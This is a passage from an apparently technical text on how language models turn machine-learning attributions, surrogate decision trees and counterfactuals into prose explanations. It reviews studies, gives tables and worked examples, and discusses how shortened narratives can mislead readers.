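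One prompt only told GPT-4 to think about the question. A second guided it through the features one at a time, asking for a score from 0 to 100 and a running ranking. Kroeger and colleagues tested the answers in two ways. For logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per feature, they compared GPT-4's top features with the features that had the largest coefficients. For neural networks, which have no such coefficients, they added a little noise to the features GPT-4 had ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. Higher is better in both tests. The table gives averages over 100 cases from two of the datasets, with the guided prompt for GPT-4:

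| Method | Blood donors, match with coefficients | Reoffending, match with coefficients | Blood donors, shift in prediction | Reoffending, shift in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.116 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
| SHAP | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Random ranking | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.090 | 0.092 |

GPT-4 came close to LIME on the neural networks and beat SHAP throughout. On a third dataset, about credit card defaults, it scored 0.65 for agreement with the coefficients, compared with 0.21 for SHAP.

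The comparison is unfair to SHAP, however. A coefficient shows how strongly the prediction reacts to a change in a feature, while a SHAP value shows how far this person's value has moved the prediction away from the average. If the formula is $3A + B$, and a person's $A$ is 0.1 above average and their $B$ is 2 above average, $A$ has the larger coefficient but contributes only 0.3, while $B$ contributes 2. SHAP correctly ranks $B$ first, and the test counts this as a mistake. The noise test has the same bias, because it also rewards features that the model reacts to strongly. GPT-4 saw the effects of small changes, so it was well placed to identify those features, but this doesn't make it a better source for a sentence such as "the loan added 40 points".

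GPT-4 was also unreliable in ways that an ordinary explainer isn't. With the simple prompt, it named the right top feature in about 1% of cases on the reoffending data, compared with 13% for random picking. Several features were almost equally important, and GPT-4 tended to list them in alphabetical order. LIME became more accurate with more samples, but when the prompt contained more than 16 samples, GPT-4 became less accurate and gave more unusable replies.

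In a third prompt, GPT-4 received a few cases with explanations from an existing explainer and had to continue the pattern. Its answers scored about as well as the explainer's. This is less impressive for logistic regression, because the order of the coefficients is the same for every case and GPT-4 could often succeed by copying the ranking from an example.

The closest later test gave much poorer results. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24 features of a consumer loan and the borrower's predicted risk, and asked them to name the four features that mattered most to the prediction. When the prediction came from a complex model made of many decision trees, only 10% to 23% of the features they named were among the top four by SHAP. Random picks would average 17%. Adding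 two solved examples to the prompt raised the overlap to between 20% and 38%.

This doesn't contradict Kroeger and colleagues' result, because the language models in the later test saw no perturbations. They had only the features' meanings and one prediction, so they could only name what usually matters in lending. When Geng and colleagues supplied the correct ranking and asked the three models to copy it, the models made one mistake in 3,000 answers, writing "Months" for "Years" in a feature name. A language model that writes an explanation without attributions or test results will probably produce a plausible guess, and readers can't tell from the text that it is a guess.

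### Answering questions by running the model

TalkToModel, the dialogue system that fills in fixed sentences, uses its language model to interpret the user's question and ordinary software to produce the answer. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who asks how diabetes predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The language model translates this into three operations: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI, and predict. The software runs them and puts the results into a template. The share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

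Other operations search for counterfactuals, list the most important features or find the groups of patients for whom the model is most often wrong. The numbers in the answer always come from a calculation, so the language model can't invent them, but it can misread the question. The best version translated 64% to 77% of test questions exactly right, depending on the dataset, and only 24% to 51% of those that combined operations in ways it had not seen in training. Slack and colleagues restrict its output to valid commands, which prevents crashes but not misunderstandings. If it selects patients under 30 by mistake, the user gets a correct calculation for the wrong patients. The template repeats the selection (for example, "age greater than 30.0"), so an attentive user may notice the mistake.

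This seems to have worked well. Slack and colleagues had 45 healthcare workers answer some questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and others with a point-and-click dashboard. Of the questions they completed, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Thirteen people with machine-learning training scored 100% and 62.5%. The questions had short factual answers, such as which of two features was more important for one patient. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' errors came from two questions that took several steps in the dashboard. The study shows that people find the right number more easily by asking for it, but it doesn't test whether a free-flowing narrative would serve them as well as the templates did.

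### Checking a what-if sentence, and where the check fails

The same operations can check text written by a language model. If a language model writes that an applicant's risk would fall to 0.45 with a loan of $1,000, a program can change the loan amount in the record to $1,000, leave everything else the same, run the risk model and compare the result with 0.45. Unlike a comparison with the attribution table, this tests the claim directly against the risk model and doesn't depend on SHAP or any other explainer.

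A perturbation test depends on the changed record making sense. One borrower in Geng and colleagues' data has a loan of $2,000 at 11.7% interest, with 36 monthly payments of $66.16. Each of these is a separate feature. If the program halves the loan and leaves the payment at $66.16, it describes a loan that can't exist, since the payment should fall to about $33. The model will still return a prediction, and the sentence will pass the check. A better test would change the payment along with the loan, but then the text should attribute the lower risk to both.

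Most related features have no exact formula connecting them. In the diabetes example, TalkToModel adds 10 to every patient's BMI and leaves their blood glucose unchanged. People who gained that much weight would often have higher glucose too, so the rise to 69.9% describes the model's response to edited records and isn't a forecast for patients who gain weight. The correct wording is therefore "the model would predict diabetes for 69.9% of them" rather than "69.9% of them would get diabetes."

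A counterfactual can describe a person who could exist and still be useless as advice. Fredes and Vitrià let DiCE change every feature freely, and as a result it proposed a change of sex. A developer can lock such features, but rules for single features won't catch every bad combination, such as a move to a profession that requires a degree the person doesn't have. Fredes and Vitrià suggest checking counterfactuals against a diagram of causes and effects, but they leave this for future work.

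The check also can't show that a change is necessary. If the model approves an applicant when the income is raised from £30,000 to £45,000, the check confirms "you would have been approved with an income of £45,000" but not "you were refused because your income was below £45,000", since a smaller loan might also have been approved at the old income. Showing that the higher income was necessary would require searching all the other changes the applicant could make. DiCE starts its search from a random point and can return different counterfactuals each time, so two people with identical records could receive different advice, and both explanations would pass the check.

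## Turning a distilled model into prose

A small decision tree has thresholds, unlike a SHAP table, which only has a number for each feature. A narrating model can therefore turn the tree into a rule such as "the model refuses loans above $10,000 to people who earn less than $30,000", which readers can apply to other cases. But the tree is a copy of the original model, and even a perfect description of the tree will mislead readers if the tree misrepresents that model.

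### From a tree to a sentence

A developer first trains a small decision tree on the complex model's answers and measures its surrogate fidelity. To explain one decision, the developer can then follow the tree's splits for that case and give this path to the narrating model.

Suppose a bank's credit model has a surrogate tree with three splits: loan size, income and missed payments. The tree has four endpoints, called leaves. The figures are invented, for 1,000 test cases:

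| Leaf | Tree's answer | Test cases | Credit model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan up to $10,000 | Approve | 600 | 576 (96%) |
| Larger loan, income below $30,000 | Refuse | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Larger loan, income of $30,000 or more, missed payment | Refuse | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Larger loan, income of $30,000 or more, no missed payment | Approve | 120 | 96 (80%) |

The tree and the bank's model agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, so surrogate fidelity is 90%. An applicant who wants $15,000, earns $45,000 and has missed a payment falls into the third leaf. A good sentence would be: "In a simplified copy of the bank's model, your income is sufficient for a loan above $10,000, but your missed payment leads to a refusal." A language model might wrongly list all three conditions as reasons for the refusal, including earning at least $30,000, because the path doesn't mark which ones were unfavourable.

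*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same process to agents, programs that choose a series of actions. Its method trains a tree on recordings of the agent's behaviour, converts the relevant path into text with a fixed procedure, and puts that text into the prompt. The paper describes the path as rules the agent "may have reasoned with", since the tree only approximates the agent's behaviour. A follow-up, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), adds that the method doesn't work with dense inputs. For example, a tree that splits on single pixels of an image would give the narrating model nothing meaningful to describe.

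### How the errors add up

The tree can differ from the credit model, and the text can differ from the tree. Suppose the tree matches the model in 90% of cases, and a reader who follows the text reaches the tree's answer in 95%. If the two kinds of error never occur in the same case, the reader reaches the model's answer in only 100 − 10 − 5 = 85% of cases.

With a yes-or-no answer, two errors on the same case cancel out. If the model refuses, the tree approves and the text misreports the tree, the reader ends up with "refuse", which is correct. Write $a$ for the agreement between tree and model and $b$ for the agreement between text and tree. If the errors are independent,

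$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = 0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

The last half a percentage point comes from cases where the text is right by accident. In the example's third leaf, where $a$ is only 0.60, agreement drops to 0.59, and even a perfect text would raise it only to 0.60.

A larger surrogate can be more faithful, but it gives the narrating model more to describe. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 clinical models and built a surrogate for each from the outputs. Its surrogates were closer to the originals than an analyst's for 29 of the 32. Their average error was 0.126 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's, or about 3 and 5 percentage points for a risk near 50%. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, both too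 many to describe in a readable paragraph.

### How well language models describe trees

In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) tested whether a language model can describe how two models differ. They created pairs of models of the same type (logistic regressions, decision trees or small neural networks) with similar accuracy but different answers in 15% to 30% of cases. They gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a sample of cases with both models' answers and asked them to describe the differences. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 then used the description and one model's answers to new cases to predict the other model's answers.

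The trees in this experiment were the models being explained, not copies of anything, so surrogate fidelity played no part. In one version of the test, the language models writing the descriptions also received each tree's splits as text. The table shows the range across the four language models, for trees that disagreed in 20% to 25% of cases:

| Dataset | All cases, samples only | All cases, with splits | Disagreements, samples only | Disagreements, with splits |
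|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.77–0.83 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.75–0.82 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.74–0.82 |
| Cars | 0.67–0.74 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.52–0.58 | 0.66–0.70 |

The scores for all cases are less impressive than they look. The trees agreed in at least 75% of cases, so Llama could have scored 0.75 to 0.80 by copying the answers it received.

The cases where the trees disagree are more informative, and their baseline is 0.50. Each pair was scored twice, with Llama predicting each tree from the other. If Llama ignored the description and gave the same answer for a patient both times, it would be right once whenever the trees disagreed. On the diabetes data, descriptions based on samples alone scored 0.50 to 0.56, so they gave Llama almost no usable information about where the trees differed. Descriptions that also included the splits scored 0.74 to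 0.82.

For logistic regressions and neural networks, adding the internal weights made little or no difference. Developers who distil a model into a tree should therefore give the tree itself, not just examples of its predictions, to the language model that writes the explanation.

A language model that sees only samples can describe a model badly. Doda and colleagues print two descriptions of the same pair of logistic regressions on blood donors. Claude wrote that Model 1 predicts a donation in a certain region and Model 2 does not. GPT-4o wrote the reverse about almost the same region, so at least one of them seems to have swapped the models. Both also gave the "Recency" of the last donation, a feature measured in months, as roughly −90 to −60, apparently because the prompt contained rescaled values under the original feature names. A program that passes a tree to a language model should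 first convert the tree's thresholds back into the original units.

### Simplifying a local tree

A single tree is often too coarse to explain a whole model, so some systems train a new tree for each case. *MAINLE* (Serafim, Férrer Filho and colleagues, 2025) uses an explainer called LORE, which trains a tree on the complex model's answers to similar cases. LORE also extracts the rule that applies to the case and some rules that would lead to a different answer. One language model turns this output into a detailed raw explanation, and another simplifies it and answers follow-up questions.

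Twenty-five people each rated a raw and a simplified explanation on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Raw | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Absence of jargon | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Completeness | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Raters found the simplified texts clearly easier to read. They also found them slightly less complete, but in a study of this size that difference could be due to chance. Both results are impressions of the text, since the raters did not compare it with the tree.

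Serafim and colleagues consider "high" simpler than "greater than 0.5". Doda and colleagues prohibit "high" and "low" in their prompt and ask for numerical ranges. "High" is easier to read, but it leaves out the threshold, which is the main thing a tree adds to a SHAP table. A text could include both, as in "a high income (above $30,000)".

The record that MAINLE passes to the writing model also has no separate entry for the tree's fidelity. Without that number, the writing model can't warn readers when the tree is a poor copy.

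### Exact descriptions of misleading trees

Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, imagine a bank that lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. Ogres never get a loan. Two trees describe this policy perfectly, one that splits on salary first and one that splits on species first. For an ogre with a low salary, they produce different explanations:

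| First split | Explanation for a low-paid ogre |
|---|---|
| Salary | "The bank refused you because you earn less than 10 coins." |
| Species | "The bank refused you because you are an ogre." |

Both trees have 100% fidelity, and each sentence describes its tree exactly. But the first sentence wrongly suggests that a raise would help. We can't use surrogate fidelity to tell these two different reasons apart.

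The data determine which tree the developer gets. A common training method chooses the split that leaves the purest groups, measured by Gini impurity. A group in which a share $p$ is creditworthy has impurity $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, and the method averages the groups' impurities, weighted by group size. Wilhelm and Zweig's sample has ten creatures: six elves, three of them well paid, and four ogres, two of them well paid. Splitting on salary gives 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.24, while splitting on species gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, so the tree splits on salary first.

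They prove that if the features are independent and the bank requires a favourable value on all of them, the feature whose favourable value is rarest always comes first in the tree. A bank that chooses the sample can therefore push the species feature further down by including more elves. If a regulator limits the tree's depth to keep it readable, species may disappear from it.

In the sample of ten, a tree cut off after the first split would approve everyone with a high salary. It would be wrong only about the two well-paid ogres, for a fidelity of 80%. In a sample of 90 elves and 10 ogres, half of each well paid, the same tree would still be wrong about every well-paid ogre, but there would be only five of them among the hundred creatures, so its fidelity would rise to 95%. A narrating model could then write "the bank lends to applicants who earn more than 10 coins" and quote a high fidelity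 score.

A balanced sample doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Wilhelm and Zweig's examples, half the creatures are elves, and the bank approves all high earners, no low earners and only the elves among middle earners. Up to half of the population can be middle earners without species becoming the first split, so the bank can refuse up to half of all ogres because of their species. These examples are simplified and have few features. A regulator could detect such discrimination without a tree, by comparing the bank's approval rates for elves and ogres.

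### Confidence for each leaf

In the credit example, fidelity is 90% overall but only 60% at one leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers queries about decision trees and attaches a separate confidence figure to each rule. If the tree is a surrogate, the confidence at a leaf is the estimated probability that the complex model gives the same answer. A narrating model given this figure could add "the simplified copy agrees with the bank's model for only 60% of applicants like you".

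For a single applicant, a program can also run both the original model and the tree and compare their outputs. If they differ, the tree can't explain the decision and the narrating model shouldn't use it. If they match, the confidence still shows how well the stated rule holds for similar people.

Fidelity can vary even within a single leaf. The second leaf of the credit tree covers 200 people with incomes below $30,000, and the credit model disagrees with the tree on 20 of them. If 15 of those 20 are among the 30 people who earn just under $30,000, fidelity is 50% for that group and 97% for everyone else in the leaf. State and colleagues warn that developers have to estimate fidelity again whenever a query narrows the region. Their tool draws 10,000 artificial cases from the narrower region and counts how often the complex model gives the expected answer. Because the tool samples evenly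 and ignores relationships between features, its estimate can differ from the fidelity for real applicants.

Local trees are also limited by how the explainer generates the similar cases. In State and colleagues' experiments, only the continuous features vary, so the tree can't split on categories or ordered grades. If someone used this procedure on the bank that discriminates against ogres, every generated case would have the same species, and no text based on the tree could reveal the effect of species.

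### Training a small language model to write like a large one

Developers can also distill the narrating model, training a small model to write narratives as a large one does, so that the writing takes less computation. In a 2025 study, Giorgi and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models on counterfactual narratives written by a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. In their full system, one small model writes three drafts and a second combines them into a final text.

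As in the earlier study of graphs, each model also fills in a form, which here lists the features that changed. The table shows how often every change in the form was correct:

| Language model | Income data | Titanic passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model (32 billion parameters) | 0.865 | 0.590 |
| Small model (0.5 billion), fine-tuned | 0.485 | 0.740 |
| Small model (3 billion), fine-tuned | 0.988 | 0.625 |
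| Drafts by the 0.5-billion model, combined by the 3-billion model | 0.980 | 0.780 |

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference, since without it neither small model scored above 0.05 on its own. Giorgi and colleagues also credit the second step, combining drafts, but on the income data the 3-billion-parameter model did just as well alone. Combining drafts helped more on the Titanic data, where even the best system got about a fifth of the forms wrong.

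Fifteen people rated the narratives for overall clarity and coherence. The full system and the large model both scored 4.4 out of 5, and the 0.5-billion model alone scored 3.0. Giorgi and colleagues did not include the 3-billion model alone in this survey, although it would be the obvious alternative for reducing compute. The full system needs 6.7 GB of memory, compared with 18.2 GB for the large model, and uses 62% less energy per narrative.

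The correctness scores again measure only form. One of the printed drafts attributes a higher predicted income partly to "older age", though the man is 33 in both versions.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, train a language model with two billion parameters to reproduce another model's estimates and explain them. The smaller model runs on a laptop, so a school can keep student records on its own machines. The training texts break each estimate down into contributions from individual features. Unlike SHAP, this method leaves a remainder, so the explanation can include the part of the estimate that the listed features don't explain. In 0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01, for example, the remainder is the final 0.01.

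Pan and colleagues first tested the approach on simulated data with known true effects. When they trained the language model on those effects, it reproduced them closely and ranked the important features perfectly. When they trained it on the estimates of an ordinary machine-learning model, nearly all the error came from those estimates, and the language model repeated it in equally fluent prose. On real data about advanced mathematics courses and college enrolment, 98.8% of the texts passed a check against the attributions they described, but this check can't detect errors in the original estimates.

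## What is lost when the explanation is shortened

A narrative can mislead readers even if every sentence matches the explainer's output. Most prompts ask for only the three or four largest attributions, and the narrating model then replaces many of the numbers with words. Both steps make the text easier to read but discard information that the reader can't recover.

### Three features out of six

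Suppose a credit model predicts a default risk of 40% on average and 50% for one applicant. Six features account for the difference:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Large loan | +0.30 |
| Savings | −0.12 |
| Missed payment | +0.10 |
| Income | −0.08 |
| Years in current job | −0.06 |
| Age | −0.04 |

A text about the top three features might read: "The large loan greatly increased the risk and a missed payment increased it further, although the applicant's savings reduced it." This is true, and the three features account for 0.52 of the total absolute attribution of 0.70, or 74%. But their SHAP values add up to +0.28, while the values for all six features add up to +0.10. A reader who assumed that only these three features mattered would expect a risk of 68%. If the bank refuses everyone above 60%, the text would seem to explain a refusal, although this applicant's score is low enough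 for a loan.

The three omitted features all lower the risk, which coverage can't reveal because it ignores signs. Naming one more feature doesn't always help either:

| Features named | Coverage | Sum of their SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | +0.30 |
| 2 | 60% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 74% | +0.28 |
| 4 | 86% | +0.20 |
| 5 | 94% | +0.14 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.10 |

Two features give a better idea of the total than three. Even five features, with a coverage of 94%, overstate the push by 40%.

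A program can work out the largest possible error before the language model writes anything. If $S$ is the sum of the named SHAP values, $U$ the total absolute attribution of the omitted features, and $G$ the full difference from the average prediction, then

$$S - U \le G \le S + U$$

In the example, $G$ must lie between 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10 and 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, so the text gets at least the overall direction right. The direction is certain to be right only if $|S| > U$. In Cedro and Martens' credit case, the two largest SHAP values were +0.13 and −0.12, which add up to +0.01, but the five largest add up to −0.09. A text about those two features would cover 71% of the five values' total absolute size but still imply a slightly positive combined contribution instead of a negative one.

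### What narrating models leave out

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often language models mention features whose SHAP values are left out of the prompt. They used cases in which a loan applicant, employee, student or law school applicant had received an unfavourable decision. Five language models got the person's whole profile but SHAP values for only the top three features. Their narratives named 94% to 99.9% of the top three features and only 2.5% to 14.2% of the others. On the credit data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named about one of the 14 features outside the top three. Whoever chooses how many SHAP values to include in the prompt therefore largely decides which features readers learn about. Since the language models had no SHAP values for the other features, anything they wrote about the influence of those features was a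 guess.

In a third of the student cases, the top three features all pushed towards passing, although the decision was to send the student to remedial classes. This was possible because the threshold was a predicted risk of only 10%. An accurate text about these three features explains why the student's risk isn't higher, but not why the student was sent to remedial classes. That reason must lie in the smaller attributions or in the base value, the average prediction from which SHAP starts, and the prompt, as Van den Bulck and colleagues describe it, contained neither.

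The selection of extra features was biased. In the law school cases, narratives mentioned an applicant's undergraduate grade average 45% of the time when it was above the average for accepted applicants and 25% of the time when it was below. This makes a rejection letter more pleasant, but it also gives applicants a more favorable picture of their profile.

Other content can also crowd out the explanation. The narratives were limited to 250 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes used part of that limit to state that race and gender had played no role. Law school narratives with this disclaimer named 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without it. The disclaimer went to 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. Narratives for non-white applicants named 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with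 28.0% when it did not.

Three features are a particularly small selection in technical data. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) reports on models that detect attacks on mobile networks. In one dataset with 92 features, each explanation had 20 to 25 features with positive SHAP values. A logic-based explainer, which looks for a set with no superfluous features, still needed 6 to 15. A text about three features would leave out at least half of those.

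### Sizes, baselines and interactions

Replacing a number with a word such as "slightly" loses the size of the attribution. In the credit example, a narrating model could write that income and age both "slightly" lowered the risk, although one SHAP value is twice the other.

*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested the opposite step, from words to numbers. Tabach asked Claude Haiku 4.5 what share of their time architects should spend on innovation if they were to spend "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" more on it. The ten words tested produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "moderately" led to 45%. When the prompt gave the current share as 75%, all ten words led to 80%.

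This was one small model doing a different task, so we can't conclude from it how people read narratives. But Tabach also summarises older studies in which people tended to agree on the order of vague expressions and disagree on the numbers they stand for. A reader can probably tell from "greatly" and "slightly" which feature mattered more, but not whether it mattered twice or ten times as much. A developer can reduce this loss by defining the words in the prompt, for example "slightly" for less than 5 percentage points, and showing the same definitions to readers.

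The baseline is easier to keep, since it takes one short sentence. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, includes a credit case in which the average score for good credit is 0.70 and the applicant's features lower it to 0.32. Without the 0.70, the applicant can't tell whether 0.32 is unusual. In the six-feature example, a contribution of +0.10 raises the risk by a quarter because the average is 40%. If the average were 10%, the same contribution would double the risk.

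The narrative should also make clear which group the average describes. A sample text from Van den Bulck and colleagues calls a 48-month loan "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. SHAP usually measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a broader group, such as all the training cases. The loan comparison is correct, but its reference point differs from that of the SHAP value next to it.

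A short text is misleading when it names only one of the features in an interaction. In the earlier example with two features, a text that mentions only the loan would attribute 0.40 to it, although 0.10 of that depends on the income being low. If two features interact this strongly, the text should name both.

### Uncertain signs and rankings

A SHAP table gives each attribution as a single number, which the narrating model turns into a definite statement such as "lowered the risk". Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos* how unreliable such a statement can be. They trained five neural networks on the same artificial data, and all predicted well. One of the four features had no effect on the true outcome, but its average attribution was −0.15, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 across the networks. With that much spread, the attribution can't have been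 negative in all five networks. A narrative based on the average would still describe the feature as lowering the prediction.

The ranking was uncertain too. Two features were equally important in the data, but their average attributions were 4.65 and 3.90. Four of the five networks ranked one of them first, and the fifth, which had the second-smallest error, ranked the other first. Laberge and colleagues recommend stating a sign or an order only if it is the same in all well-performing models. Here the text could say that these two features mattered most without ranking them, which is vaguer than a full ranking but better supported.

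Similar disagreements occur in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and found that 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order. If the third- and fourth-ranked features are such a pair, which one appears in a three-feature explanation depends on chance. In heart-disease data, *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) found that one model ranked two blood pressure readings as the most important features, while other models in the same ensemble ranked them at the bottom.

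Someone who wants to know why a model refused them still needs that model's attributions, whatever other models would have done. Disagreement between models matters once the explanation suggests a more general reason, for example that blood pressure is the main cause of a patient's risk.

Uncertainty can also come from a small number of training cases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a decision tree fixed and adds a few imaginary cases with unknown outcomes. If 10 of the 30 people in a leaf defaulted, one extra person would put the estimated risk between 10/31 and 11/31, or about 32% to 35%. Each feature's SHAP value then becomes an interval instead of a single number. When the interval includes zero, the narrating model could write that the direction of the feature's effect is uncertain, but only if the prompt contains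 the interval.

*φ-Table* (2025) points out that a feature can be important without consistently raising or lowering a model's predictions. For example, very high and very low blood pressure might both raise a patient's predicted risk. A summary of the whole model that only lists the most important features leaves this out, and one that gives each feature a single direction is wrong for some patients.

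### Templates, GPT-3.5 and heatmaps compared

Feldhus and colleagues ran an early experiment on how readers respond to these losses. They explained the predictions of BERT, an older language model, on two tasks, sorting film reviews into positive and negative and news items into four topics. They used Integrated Gradients to give every word an attribution. Readers saw one of four displays: a heatmap that coloured the words, passages extracted by a separate program (for reviews only), text generated from a template, or text written by GPT-3.5.

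To fill the templates, a program moved a window across the item to find groups of nearby words with high average attributions. It added the five words with the highest attributions, joined neighbouring words into phrases and kept the phrases with the best coverage. It then put these into fixed sentences, such as a statement that certain words were most important. GPT-3.5 received the whole item with a score after each word and a request for a brief explanation.

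Feldhus and colleagues asked ten people with a background in computational linguistics to read items, each with one kind of explanation, guess the classifier's answer, and rate the explanation from 1 to 7. Seven people judged each of the 80 reviews and 120 news items. The researchers removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's texts so that the texts wouldn't give away the answer.

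| | Heatmap | Extracted passages | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: correct guesses | 90.8% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 4.73 | 4.19 | 4.46 | 5.80 |
| Reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: correct guesses | 79.8% | – | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| News: helpfulness | 5.26 | – | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | – | 4.90 | 5.77 |

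The classifier labelled 75% of the reviews and 53% of the news items correctly. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true label would therefore have scored the same percentages, so the explanations seem to have helped.

On reviews, GPT-3.5 did best on every measure. On news, people found its texts the most helpful but guessed slightly less accurately with them than with the heatmap or the template. The gap was larger for news items the classifier had got wrong, where people guessed correctly 64.5% of the time with GPT-3.5's texts and 70.2% with the heatmap. Even when people guessed wrongly on news, they rated GPT-3.5's texts 4.40 for helpfulness, compared with 3.34 for the templates, so they apparently didn't notice that information was missing.

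GPT-3.5 named fewer of the words with the highest attributions than the templates did. It tended to skip words whose importance is hard to understand, such as "the" or "of". If the classifier relied on such words, someone looking for faults in it would need to know. Paraphrasing also caused some errors, such as changing "good premise" to "bad premise" in one film review.

Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to predict the classifier's answer from the explanation alone. On news, T5 was right 91.9% of the time with templates and 69.2% with GPT-3.5's texts. On reviews, the figures were 94.3% and 81.3%. Some of the gap may be due to GPT-3.5's texts being tested on harder cases. Its figures match 83 out of 120 news items and 65 out of 80 reviews, which are the sample sizes in the human study, and those samples deliberately included many classifier mistakes. The template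 figures probably come from different cases, since no whole number out of 120 or 80 gives those percentages.

In a final questionnaire, eight of the participants rated the usefulness of various properties of the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Numerical scores averaged 2.38, associations and context 4.50, and summaries of the input 4.75. The participants thus saw the least use in the part that comes directly from the explainer and the most in the parts that the language model adds.

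### What a coverage of 94% means

NEURON, a clinical system that predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, has one of the highest reported coverage figures. Its narratives cover 94% of the total absolute attribution, also called the SHAP mass. This shows that the full narratives mention nearly all the large factors a clinician could recognise, but it doesn't mean that only 6% of the explanation is missing.

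One reason is that the total leaves out some features. NEURON's developers excluded SHAP values below 0.01 and a group of features that encode a patient's diagnoses as long lists of numbers with no individual meaning. If the excluded features made up a third of the full attribution, the narratives would cover only 63% of it.

Ordinary code also writes the passages that list the main features with their values and effects, and the language model receives these passages in its prompt. The language model then adds an overall interpretation, which a busy clinician would probably read first. The developers' printed example mentions poor kidney function, low urine output, low blood oxygen and respiratory failure, all of which raise the risk. It omits the sizes of these effects and anything that lowers the risk, so we can learn little about the interpretation from the full narrative's coverage.

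The 94% is an average over 30 narratives, all generated from prompts with the same patient data and SHAP values. The figure therefore seems to describe one hospital stay, and coverage could be quite different for other patients.

The narratives scored 72% on a stricter measure, which also requires the right value and direction for each feature. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the developers compared each narrative with a slightly different set of SHAP values from the one in the prompt.

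### How many features to name

A short text works best when a few features account for most of the attribution. Feldhus and colleagues looked separately at items where the template had above-average coverage, which usually meant that a few words dominated. For these items, correct guesses with templates rose from 87.5% to 92.2% on reviews and from 79.5% to 84.6% on news. Correct guesses with the other displays also rose.

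*CLE-SH* (2024) presents a program that automatically chooses how many features to include. It compares features by their average absolute SHAP values and cuts the list where the difference is statistically significant. By default it keeps between 10 and 20 features, which suits a report on a whole model but is far too many for a paragraph about one person. The method also doesn't check how much the omitted features contribute in total.

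For a single prediction, a reasonable rule is to name features in order of absolute size until two conditions hold:

- They cover at least 80% of the total absolute attribution.
- Their sum is within 20% of the full difference from the baseline.

If this takes more than five features, the text should name the largest few and give the sum of the rest. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the second condition catches the problem that coverage misses. In the six-feature example, four features are enough for the first condition, while even five fail the second. A better short text would be:

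"The average risk is 40%. The large loan raised this applicant's risk by 30 percentage points and a missed payment raised it by 10, while savings lowered it by 12. Three smaller factors together lowered it by another 18, which gives a risk of 50%."

This text names the same three features as before, but the numbers now add up.

If dozens of small attributions make up most of the total, a single figure for "the rest" explains very little, and it is better to group related features. *Sakura at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) does this for a model that predicts how difficult words are for language learners, adding up the SHAP values within each group. In the credit example, savings and income could become "finances" (−0.20), and age and years in the job could become "personal circumstances" (−0.10). With the loan and the missed payment, that makes four items, which still add up to +0.10. But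 the groups should not mix large effects with opposite signs. Combining the loan with the savings would give +0.18 and hide how much the savings helped.

Some features deserve a mention even when their SHAP values are small. Age has the smallest SHAP value in the example, so a rule based on size drops it first. But an applicant or regulator who suspects age discrimination needs to know that the model used age, and that age lowered this applicant's risk by 4 points.

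## How the match between text and attributions is measured

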